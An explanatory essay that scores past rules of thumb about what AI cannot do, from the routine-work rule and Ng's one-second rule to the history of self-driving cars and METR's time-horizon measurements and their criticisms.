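# How well past rules of thumb about AI's task limits have aged

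## How to score a claim about what AI cannot do

Rules of thumb about the limits of artificial intelligence (AI) are short, general tests of which tasks AI can and cannot do. Economists and AI researchers have published them since the 1980s. They are appealing because people can apply them without technical training.

One of the best-known rules of thumb comes from Andrew Ng's *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), written for business executives. Ng wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, "we can probably automate it using AI either now or in the ...". In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a machine can do by "following explicit programmed rules", while tasks that demand flexibility or creativity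 "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". François Chollet wrote in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) that anything requiring reasoning, including computer programming, was beyond deep learning models, the leading AI technique of the day, "no matter how much data you throw at them".

### What a rule has to fix

To test such a rule against what machines have done since, one has to know which property of tasks it uses to set the limit, which kind of system and which period it covers, and whether it describes what AI can do, what AI cannot do, or both.

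The property is usually the easiest to find. Ng uses duration and Chollet the need for reasoning. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) use several. They expected jobs to resist automation if they involve complex perception and handling of objects, creativity, or social intelligence. People must be able to tell whether a task has the property without first seeing whether a machine can do it. For the one-second rule, they can time a person doing the task. The routine-work rule is harder to apply because Autor and colleagues define a routine task as one that a machine can accomplish by following programmed rules, so a careless reader could relabel any task "routine" once a computer can do it.

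Most authors also had a particular kind of system in mind. Autor and colleagues meant machines that execute explicit instructions, and they noted that pattern-recognition software was under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, listed eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning (software that learns from data), and restricted them to the method that dominated the field at the time. If a new kind of system later does a task that such a rule had ruled out, the author can fairly reply that the rule was about the old kind. That is little help to someone who chose a career believing that "computers can't do this". So a rule may need two scores, one for what its author wrote and one for the broader claim that readers took from it.

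Claims about what AI cannot do cover very different periods. Autor and colleagues wrote "at present" and "(yet)", and the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, attached "thus far" to several of the limits he described. Later progress cannot refute a claim about the present, though it can show how quickly the claim stopped being useful. Frey and Osborne looked ahead "over the next decade or two". Chollet named no date, but he also made a prediction, arguing that more layers and more training data would only superficially ease the problem.

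### The can-do reading and the cannot-do reading

Every rule of this sort picks out a set of tasks and can be read in two ways. On the *can-do reading*, AI can do every task in the set. On the *cannot-do reading*, AI can do no task outside it. Neither reading implies the other. For example, "A pocket calculator can add whole numbers" is true on the can-do reading but false on the cannot-do reading, because calculators can also multiply.

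Writers and readers sometimes treat a claim about what AI can do as a claim about what it cannot do. Ng's sentence covers only tasks that take less than a second, but a year later Brynjolfsson and Mitchell cited it to support their claim that machine learning would do less well on video games where the best move depends on events long past and on background knowledge of the world. Frey and Osborne made both kinds of claim. They identified three areas as difficult to automate and argued that, given enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task outside them. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, instead compared difficulties, observing in 1988 that adult-level reasoning was easier to give a computer than a small child's ability to see and move. His essay *The Universal Robot* describes robot programs of the 1970s that took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Scoring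 a comparison like his requires determining which ability machines reached first, and by how much.

We can show how the counting works by testing an invented rule, "a pocket calculator can do a task if the answer is a number", on ten tasks whose outcomes nobody disputes.

| | The calculator can do it | The calculator cannot do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the line** (the answer is a number) | Add up a grocery bill; find the square root of 1,849; work out a 15% tip | Count the people in a photograph; guess a stranger's age; read a mercury thermometer |
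| **Outside the line** (the answer is not a number) | Decide which of two phone plans costs less | Translate a letter; tie a shoelace; name a tune |

The rule puts six tasks inside the line, and the calculator fails at three of them, so the can-do reading is wrong half the time. It puts four tasks outside, and the calculator manages one, so the cannot-do reading is wrong a quarter of the time. Reporting only that the rule sorted six of the ten tasks correctly would hide this difference, which matters to someone using the bottom row to choose a job that calculators won't take over, or the top row to decide whether to buy calculators.

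The result also depends heavily on who picks the tasks. If two more sums replaced the photograph and the thermometer, the can-do reading would be wrong on one task in six instead of three. The fairest place to start is probably with the examples given by the rule's author, who chose them before anyone knew how they would turn out. Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of non-routine tasks. Ng's examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Starting with the author's examples also helps a little to avoid remembering only the rules or examples that failed.

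The score should also depend on whether the machine did the original task or people changed the task to suit the machine. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation. Frey and Osborne describe how Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, got its robots to navigate warehouses by sticking bar codes on the floor. The bar codes let the robots move goods but did not give them the ability to find their way through a stranger's house, so it would be a mistake to score navigation as solved.

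### Rules are not forecasts, and capability is not deployment

A dated forecast names an event and a deadline, so it can be judged true or false once the deadline passes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, made one in 2016. Osborne quotes him in *Technology at work* as saying that deep learning would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, "within five years". A rule of thumb gives a way of sorting tasks, often with no deadline.

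Boys Who Cried AI, a website that catalogues predictions about AI, lists Ng's one-second rule with an expected arrival date of 2021 and marks it incorrect. But Ng gave no such date. His phrase "the near future" is arguably too vague to test, and a scorer may want to try several deadlines to see how much the answer changes. It is unreasonable, though, to supply a single deadline and then mark Ng wrong for missing it.

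The other common confusion is between *capability*, what a system can do when tested, and *deployment*, its regular use in real work. Hinton's forecast was about capability, but ten years later journalists answered it with facts about jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reported growing demand for radiologists and average pay of $571,000 in 2025. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, pointed to a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, though technicians operate the scanners and don't interpret the images. These figures count against Hinton's accompanying advice to stop training radiologists, but they don't show whether software reads a scan better than a doctor does.

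Evidence on capability looks different. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that help detect abnormalities, measure tumours and flag findings a doctor might miss, and some that suggest diagnoses. But this evidence doesn't include the comparison needed to test Hinton's claim, in which software and radiologists would read the same scans and have their errors counted.

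AI can be capable of a task long before it is widely used for it. Frey and Osborne mention cheap labour, regulation and public resistance as reasons. Jobs also consist of many different tasks. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell observed that a system that reads medical images well may be of little use for conferring with other doctors or comforting a patient. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) also distinguishes between taking over tasks within jobs and taking over the jobs themselves.

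Both confusions appear in the long argument over Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. *Oops* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, took this to mean that technology would probably eliminate 47% of jobs within 20 years, and checked that prediction against employment data. It found that the economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. Employment of insurance underwriters, a high-risk occupation, had grown by 16.4%, while that of recreational therapists, whom Frey and Osborne rated safest, had fallen by 8.9%.

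Yet the 2013 paper explicitly declined to estimate how many jobs employers would automate. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, repeated the point and added that the study was not a prediction and had implied nothing about pace. They are right that it was not a prediction, but their claim about pace is harder to square with the original text, in which they expected that the high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". The study is most fairly described as making a claim about capability with a loose date. Employment figures can't settle that claim, but tests of what machines can do by the early 2030s could.

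### The kinds of system behind the rules

For most of the history of computing, programmers wrote out software's instructions by hand. Autor and colleagues trace the idea to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove whatever pattern a chain of punched cards specified. A hand-written program must state what the machine does in every situation, so the programmer has to know the procedure and be able to spell it out. Nobody can spell out the procedure for many everyday skills. People recognise faces, for example, without being able to say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi was describing this kind of knowledge when he wrote that we know more than we can tell.

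*Supervised learning* removes the need for engineers to write the procedure themselves. They collect many examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, and an algorithm searches for a procedure that reproduces the pairs. This method needs a lot of data. According to Ng, software that detects people in photographs needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and speech recognition needed tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts.

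The learning system is now usually a *neural network*, a large set of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. In Marcus's example, the network identifies handwritten digits. The pixels of an image enter the first layer as numbers, each later layer combines the numbers from the one before, and the units of the last layer stand for the possible digits. When the answer is wrong, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and training then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. After enough examples, the network usually answers correctly. *Deep learning* is the use of networks with many layers. An influential image-recognition network of 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from about a million images.

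In *reinforcement learning*, the system isn't given the right answers. It makes attempts, receives a score, and adjusts to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The AI company DeepMind used this method to train networks to play Atari video games, with the pixels on the screen as input and joystick movements as output. Reinforcement learning takes a great many attempts, so its early successes came in games, where a computer can easily play millions of rounds of Go or chess against itself. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell noted that most real-world work has no such perfect simulation.

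A *language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text already contains the next word, so nobody has to label the examples. Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems. The model produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time, with a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. It therefore helps to have the model write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text the model continues from, so a longer chain gives it more computation for the problem and a place to keep partial results. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps to finish a task. Ordinary software carries out the actions the model specifies, such as searching the web or running a program, and feeds the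 results back to it until the task is done or the attempt ends.

Researchers compare systems on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. According to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, the best systems' error rate on ImageNet, a classic benchmark of labelled pictures, fell from more than 30% in 2010 to less than 3% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for people. The human figure is important because if "can do" meant perfection, people would fail too. A benchmark measures capability on the tasks it contains, and a system may do worse on slightly different tasks.

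### Six older rules

| Rule | Date | Author | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's paradox | 1988 | Hans Moravec | Adult-level performance at reasoning tasks is comparatively easy to program; the perception and mobility of a one-year-old are difficult or impossible. |
| The routine-work rule | 2003 | Autor and colleagues | Computers can do tasks that follow explicit rules, but not yet those that need flexibility, creativity, general problem-solving or complex communication. |
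| The creative-and-social rule | 2013 | Frey and Osborne | Work that needs creative or social intelligence, or complex perception and manipulation, is unlikely to be automated within a decade or two. |
| The one-second rule | 2016 | Ng | AI can probably do, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. |
| The patterns-not-reasoning rule | 2017–2018 | Chollet; Marcus | Deep learning maps inputs to outputs well when it has many similar examples, but reasoning and long-term planning are beyond it (Chollet), or it has so far struggled with open-ended inference (Marcus). |
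| The narrow-task rule | 2017 | Brynjolfsson and Mitchell | Machine learning suits tasks with well-defined inputs and outputs, plentiful examples and clear feedback, and is less likely to succeed elsewhere. |

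## The rule that computers can do only routine work

By the early 2000s economists had known for years that industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. They usually called this "skill-biased technical change", but Autor and colleagues pointed out that the name did not explain the pattern. They tried to explain it with their routine-work rule. They broke jobs down into tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of them a computer could do by following explicit programmed rules.

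### The grid of tasks

The economists divided tasks into routine and nonroutine, then split each group into manual work and cognitive work, which here means work with information or with other people. They expected computers to affect the four groups quite differently.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping; calculation; repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's. Computers replace many workers. | Forming and testing hypotheses; medical diagnosis; legal writing; persuading and selling; managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
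| **Manual** | Picking or sorting; repetitive assembly. Computers replace many workers. | Janitorial work; truck driving. Computers make little difference. |

In this scheme, a task is routine if someone can spell out every step in advance, whether or not it is easy or dull. Adding up a thousand figures without a mistake is routine because anyone who knows arithmetic can list the steps, even though most people would find it hard to do. Cleaning an unfamiliar office is nonroutine, despite being easy for most people, because nobody can write down in advance what to do about every cable, chair leg and half-full coffee cup.

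To get from tasks to jobs and wages, the economists built a small model. Output (Q) depends on nonroutine work (N) and on routine work, which either people (R) or computers (C) can do equally well:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how heavily production relies on nonroutine work. Employers won't pay a person more for routine work than a computer costs to do the same amount, so the routine wage falls in proportion to the price of computing. Production needs both kinds of work, so cheaper routine work makes nonroutine work more valuable. If β is one half, for example, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the nonroutine wage. Workers who can do either then move into nonroutine work, and computers do the routine work they leave.

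### A left turn against traffic

Levy and Murnane developed the idea in their book *The New Division of Labor* (2004), which has a chapter called "Why People Still Matter". They arranged tasks along a spectrum, with arithmetic and other tasks that have well-understood rules at one end. Approving a mortgage belongs near that end, because a lender can reduce much of the decision to a formula based on the applicant's credit score. They put tasks that depend on recognising patterns, such as driving, at the other end.

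The blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes the passage, in which a driver turning left across oncoming traffic faces "a wall of images and sounds" from cars, traffic lights, storefronts, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman. The driver must estimate each object's size and position and how likely it is to be a hazard. Levy and Murnane thought it enormously difficult "at present" to put this knowledge into software, except in highly structured situations. Frey and Osborne later singled out another sentence by Levy and Murnane, who found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate a driver's behaviour".

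The argument underneath has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer can do a task only if a programmer gives it explicit instructions for every step.
2. People do many things, including driving, without being able to state the steps.
3. So computers cannot do those things.

The economist David Autor later named the second premise Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell (*Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, 2014). Polanyi had himself used driving as an example, writing that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. Autor added breaking an egg over the edge of a mixing bowl, identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis.

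The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and in 2004 they were at least nearly true. Autor and colleagues had noted that speech recognition software, which did learn from examples, could recognize words and short phrases but handle only rudimentary conversation. According to the Computer History Museum, in the year the book came out, the US military's research agency DARPA challenged dozens of teams to build self-driving vehicles, and none finished the desert course.

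### The record before machine learning

To test the rule, the economists needed a way to identify routine tasks that didn't depend on what computers had already taken over. They used the US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. They measured routine cognitive work by how far a job required people to meet set limits, tolerances or standards, and counted responsibility for directing and planning as nonroutine. The main ratings dated from 1977, before most offices had computers. But the ratings only approximate the definition of routine work. For instance, the economists used finger dexterity to measure routine manual work.

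Autor and colleagues found that industries with more routine work in 1960 had adopted more computers by 1997. Each additional 10 percentage points in an industry's share of routine work typically went with about 13 percentage points more of its workers using computers. But routine work accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in computer use among 140 industries.

The timing also fits. The economists ranked jobs from 0 to 100 by how much of each kind of work they involved in 1960. During the 1960s the average job rose in the ranking for routine cognitive work. Between 1970 and 1998 it fell 8.7 points in that ranking and rose 11.5 points in the ranking for nonroutine work with other people. Both shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The model could account for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers over the same period.

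The grid also implied that computers would reduce the share of middle-paid jobs, and later data supported this. Routine tasks are common in middle-paid jobs such as bookkeeping and factory work, while nonroutine tasks are common in high-paid jobs such as management and low-paid jobs such as cleaning. According to Autor, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. The share of middle-wage jobs also fell in all 16 European Union countries he looked at between 1993 and 2010.

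This evidence is about deployment, and other things were changing at the same time. Autor acknowledged that growth in the best-paid occupations slowed sharply after 2000, which the theory hadn't predicted. He suspected that the bursting of the dot-com bubble and competition from Chinese imports had weakened the job market more than computers had. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt, whose 2013 critique he discussed at length, disputed much of the story, including whether low-wage service jobs had grown at all before the 2000s. Even so, the rule was a good guide to which work employers would give to computers in the last three decades of the twentieth century, and it explained why computers threatened bookkeepers' jobs more than janitors'.

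The can-do reading is a little shakier. The grid lists "picking or sorting" as routine, but in 2014 Autor wrote that no robot could viably replace the people who pick goods from warehouse shelves, because the job takes too much dexterity and object recognition. Perhaps the 2003 grid was meant to cover only simpler kinds of picking.

### The premise that machine learning removed

Autor used the task of recognising a chair to explain what had changed. A programmer might start by telling the computer that a chair has legs, arms, a seat and a back. But some chairs have no arms and some have no legs, and a definition loose enough to include them also includes tables. Any schoolchild can recognise chairs more reliably without being able to explain how. With supervised learning, the programmer doesn't have to write a definition, because the algorithm learns from labelled pictures which features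 make an object more likely to be a chair.

This removes the premise that a programmer has to supply explicit instructions for every step, so Polanyi's paradox is no longer a reason to think that machines will fail. The paradox is still true of people, who are no better at explaining how they recognise a chair than they were in 1966. Autor pointed out that a trained system can't tell its programmers why it does what it does either.

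Autor called machine learning an "end-run" around the paradox but found the results uneven. One of his examples was IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but in the same match gave Toronto as the answer to a question about US cities. He reported that some researchers expected learning systems to match or exceed people as data and computing power grew, while others thought the systems would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

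He seems to have sided with the doubters. He argued that a chair is an object made for sitting on. A traffic cone looks somewhat like one, but a person who thinks about the human body can tell that it would make a bad seat. A program that learns only from pictures may never learn what things are for. He concluded that the challenges of automating tasks that need flexibility, judgment and common sense "remain immense". He didn't say how long they would remain so, and he acknowledged that the systems of the day were prototypes in a fast-improving field. But his list of skills that people can't explain included writing a persuasive paragraph, which language models now do all the time.

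Some economists and computer scientists kept the old test longer than others. According to Reich (2013), Levy and Murnane's *Dancing with Robots* still described computers as extremely good at tasks that people can organise into "rules-based routines", nearly a decade after their book. By 2017 Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had proposed criteria based on what machines can learn from examples. The Oxford economist Daniel Susskind argued that the task-based approach had often underestimated what new technologies could do, and his first example too was driving.

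### Driving as a test of the rule

Driving is the natural test of the rule because the 2003 paper used city driving as an example and the 2004 book used the left turn. The result is hard to judge, though, because a vehicle that drives itself on one road on one afternoon is very different from a self-driving taxi that anyone can order.

The first demonstrations of self-driving came before the rule. In the 1980s, according to the Computer History Museum, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns got a Mercedes van to drive itself for hundreds of miles on highways. That doesn't contradict what the economists wrote about cities and left turns, but it fits poorly with their including truck driving in their grid, since trucks cover most of their miles on highways.

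Google announced its self-driving cars in October 2010, six years after *The New Division of Labor*. According to *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, the company's founders had set the engineers two challenges. The cars first had to cover 100,000 miles on public roads. They then had to complete ten routes of 100 miles each, some of them through the middle of San Francisco, and a run didn't count if the person in the driver's seat touched the wheel or the brakes. The team needed about a year and a half to master the ten routes, and the cars must have made many left turns against traffic in that time.

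In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee cited these cars as a sign of how quickly expert judgments about computers could go out of date. They read Levy and Murnane as concluding that driving "would remain a human task for the foreseeable future". Levy and Murnane's own wording, "at present", was more careful, but the stronger claim that readers took from their book looked doubtful within six years.

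But it wasn't yet clear that the cars had overcome Polanyi's paradox. Autor described another way to automate a task nobody can fully explain, which he called environmental control. Engineers simplify the surroundings, as Kiva did with its bar codes, until the machine no longer needs human flexibility. Factories do this by bringing each new car to a windshield-fitting robot at exactly the same angle, whereas replacing a broken windshield in somebody's driveway still takes a technician. Autor argued that Google's car also relied on environmental control. It compared its sensor data with painstaking hand-made maps of every road, signal and sign, which made it "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks". If it met an unexpected detour, or a police officer directing traffic where the map showed a signal, it prompted the person on board to take over.

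The person in the front seat was the main difference between the demonstrations and a service. Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, estimated that the car alone could go only about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake, and he considered the risk too high. Rain caused trouble because the lasers bounced off shiny surfaces. By the autumn of 2012, the team believed it had finished a car that could drive itself safely on highways, and Google lent some to employees for their commutes. According to the *Wall Street Journal* excerpt in *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* (2015), the cars did well, but sharing the driving between a computer and a person did not work, so Google decided to build a car that needed no driver. That was much harder because the engineers could no longer leave the strangest situations to a person.

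### Missed promises and ordinary service

After 2010, most of the errors were overestimates instead. Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017) counted more than 30 companies working on driverless cars, and the most optimistic of them expected the cars to be in regular use in as little as three to five years. By 2022, the end of that period, driverless taxis were operating in parts of a few cities, but no carmaker was selling a car that could do without a driver. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, was more cautious. He told the *Boston Globe*, in a story summarised in *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017), that safe left turns alone would take five to ten years to perfect, because a car has to guess what other drivers and pedestrians will do next. His range, 2022 to 2027, looks about right.

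Some of the difficulty came from the kind of tacit knowledge Polanyi described. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017) described the "Pittsburgh Left", a local custom in which the first driver at a green light lets one oncoming car turn left in front of them. No traffic code contains it. People pick it up within days of moving to the city, but a car that follows only the official rules will misjudge what the oncoming driver is about to do. People find left turns hard too, and Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* ranks those without a protecting signal among the hardest manoeuvres for any driver.

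Publicity made self-driving technology look closer to ready than it was. In 2016 a truck drove itself 120 miles across Colorado to deliver 50,000 cans of Budweiser. According to *RoboTruckers*, a draft book chapter on automation in trucking, it travelled with a safety driver, four state patrol cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the state barred the company from further tests. Even if the driving were solved, according to the chapter, truckers would keep their jobs for some time because they also inspect the vehicle twice a day, secure and monitor the freight, make repairs and deal with customers and paperwork.

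In October 2020, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. The first convincing demonstration came six years after the 2004 book, a public service in easy suburban traffic came after sixteen years, and a service open to all in a dense city came after twenty. The rule is wrong about driving if it is read as a claim about what computers cannot do. Yet someone who relied on it in 2004 when deciding to become a taxi driver would have worked for many years before facing driverless competition.

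Waymo has since expanded to other cities, including Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over tens of millions of driverless miles, it has reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. The comparison is the company's own and depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but over that distance the gap is too large to be due to chance.

A low crash rate is weak evidence that the cars handle the strangest situations well, since a car can badly misread a police roadblock without hitting anything. In such situations, Google's early car could hand control to the person on board. Waymo's cars have no driver, but they can request advice from remote staff when they can't interpret a scene. Waymo has also recalled its software more than once to correct how its cars responded to objects in the road.

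Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, five years after it opened its driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs, even though highways were expected to be the easy part. *RoboTruckers* described them as the place where autonomous vehicles drive best.

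## The rule that AI can do what takes a person one second

Once engineers could train machines on examples, people needed a new way to guess which tasks a machine could learn. Ng offered executives a rule in the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2016, when he led an AI team of about 1,200 people at Baidu, a Chinese internet company. He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task "with less than one second ...", AI can "probably" automate it now or soon. The rule covers only mental tasks, so it excludes physical skills such as catching a ball.

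Ng's examples included watching security video, predicting collisions with pedestrians, and finding and removing abusive online posts. He called such tasks "ripe for automation" but warned that they often belong to a larger business process and that companies would have to work out how the parts fit together.

The rule covers more paid work than it might seem to, because some jobs are largely a series of one-second judgments. A guard who watches a monitor and makes one judgment a second makes 28,800 in an eight-hour shift.

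### From a can-do rule to a limit

Ng used the rule only to say what AI can do, not what it can't. He kept to that two months later when Lashinsky interviewed him onstage at a Las Vegas electronics show, according to *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones* (Lashinsky, 2017). Ng did mention some limits there, saying that machines are bad at context and that it would be a "long, long time" before a computer could conduct an entertaining onstage interview. But he didn't derive either claim from the one-second rule.

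Readers understandably took one second as a limit anyway. Ng titled his article as an explanation of what AI can and can't do, and the rule was the only test in it. He also wrote that almost all recent progress had come from a single type of AI, that human intelligence does much more, and that there was "no clear path yet" to higher levels of intelligence. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell read the rule as a limit when they made their 2017 prediction about video games.

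### Why a second was a plausible limit

Ng had a single type of AI in mind, supervised learning, which he described as quickly turning an input into a simple response. The image-recognition networks of the time used each layer only once per picture, so they couldn't spend longer on a hard picture than on an easy one, or save a partial result and come back to it.

People seem to recognise faces in a similar way. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so a judgment made in half a second can involve only about a hundred neural steps in a row, as the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982. The deepest well-known image networks of 2015 had about 150 layers. The comparison is loose, since one layer doesn't correspond to one neural step, and Ng did not make it in his article. But it suggests why networks could learn to recognise faces but not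 to fill in tax returns, where each line depends on results from earlier lines.

Quick judgments are also easy to collect as training examples, which supervised learning needs in large numbers. A person who labels one picture a second can label 100,000 in about 28 hours. If each example took an hour, 100,000 would take one person about 50 years of full-time work.

Longer tasks also give errors more chances to build up. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. It can do better only if it detects and corrects its mistakes, which the systems Ng described could not do.

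### How to measure the length of task AI can do

To test whether one second really is a limit, one needs tasks of many different lengths and a record of how long people take to do them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has built the best-known collection. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used it to calculate each model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. They worked in four steps:

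1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script (a short program of typed commands). In an eight-hour task, it makes a program for testing financial trades run much faster.
2. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits quantities that vary by multiples. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. For 21 tasks without a timing, researchers estimated the length.
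3. They had each model attempt each task about eight times, and scored every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the formula

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the bracket by the same amount as going from one hour to two.

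If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the formula gives it a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task, 33% for a four-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of 30 minutes or less, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar or slightly larger gap in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

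A model's time horizon measures how hard a task it can do, though people often assume that a two-hour horizon means the model can work on its own for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated results, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also does not count many short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one at the same time. By the same logic, a guard's 28,800 glances at a monitor are one-second tasks, so software that took over the whole shift would not show that AI can do tasks that take a person more than a second.

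### From two seconds to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The horizon of OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was 110 minutes. Later that year Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

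| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | METR's task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | original |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | original |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | original |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | original |
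| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | enlarged |
| Best public models | measured November 2026 | up to 27 hours | new, harder |

The horizon grew from 2 seconds to 27 hours in 93 months. That is a 48,600-fold increase, or about 15.6 doublings, which works out to one about every six months. This average is rough because METR changed its tasks twice during that period and the first and last rows don't measure quite the same thing. The pace seems to have increased. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (about 6.8 months) for 2019 to early 2025, while Kinniment and colleagues put the recent one at about 3.6 months.

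One second was surprisingly close to the actual limit in early 2019, more than two years after Ng's article. By March 2023 it was too short by a factor of 300, and by November 2026 by a factor of nearly 100,000.

Unlike Ng's photo tagger, the systems in the later rows write out a chain of thought, run programs and see the results, so they can catch some of their errors before these build up. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Twelve of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that didn't work, compared with two of o1's. But o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, twice as many as GPT-4, perhaps partly because the tasks it failed were harder.

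### Criticisms of the time horizon

METR's chart of these horizons is so familiar that people often call it "the METR graph". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described the graph as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal. Critics have questioned both the numbers on the chart and what they mean.

One problem is the shortage of long tasks. As models improve, they succeed at nearly everything in the collection, so the result depends on the few tasks they still fail. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the estimate literally. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The new set used in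 November contains longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Even measured human times are rough. METR found in its own data that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, while 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are probably shorter than they seem, because an unusually slow attempt can put a task in that group. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

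A different correction has the opposite effect. METR leaves out the times of people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

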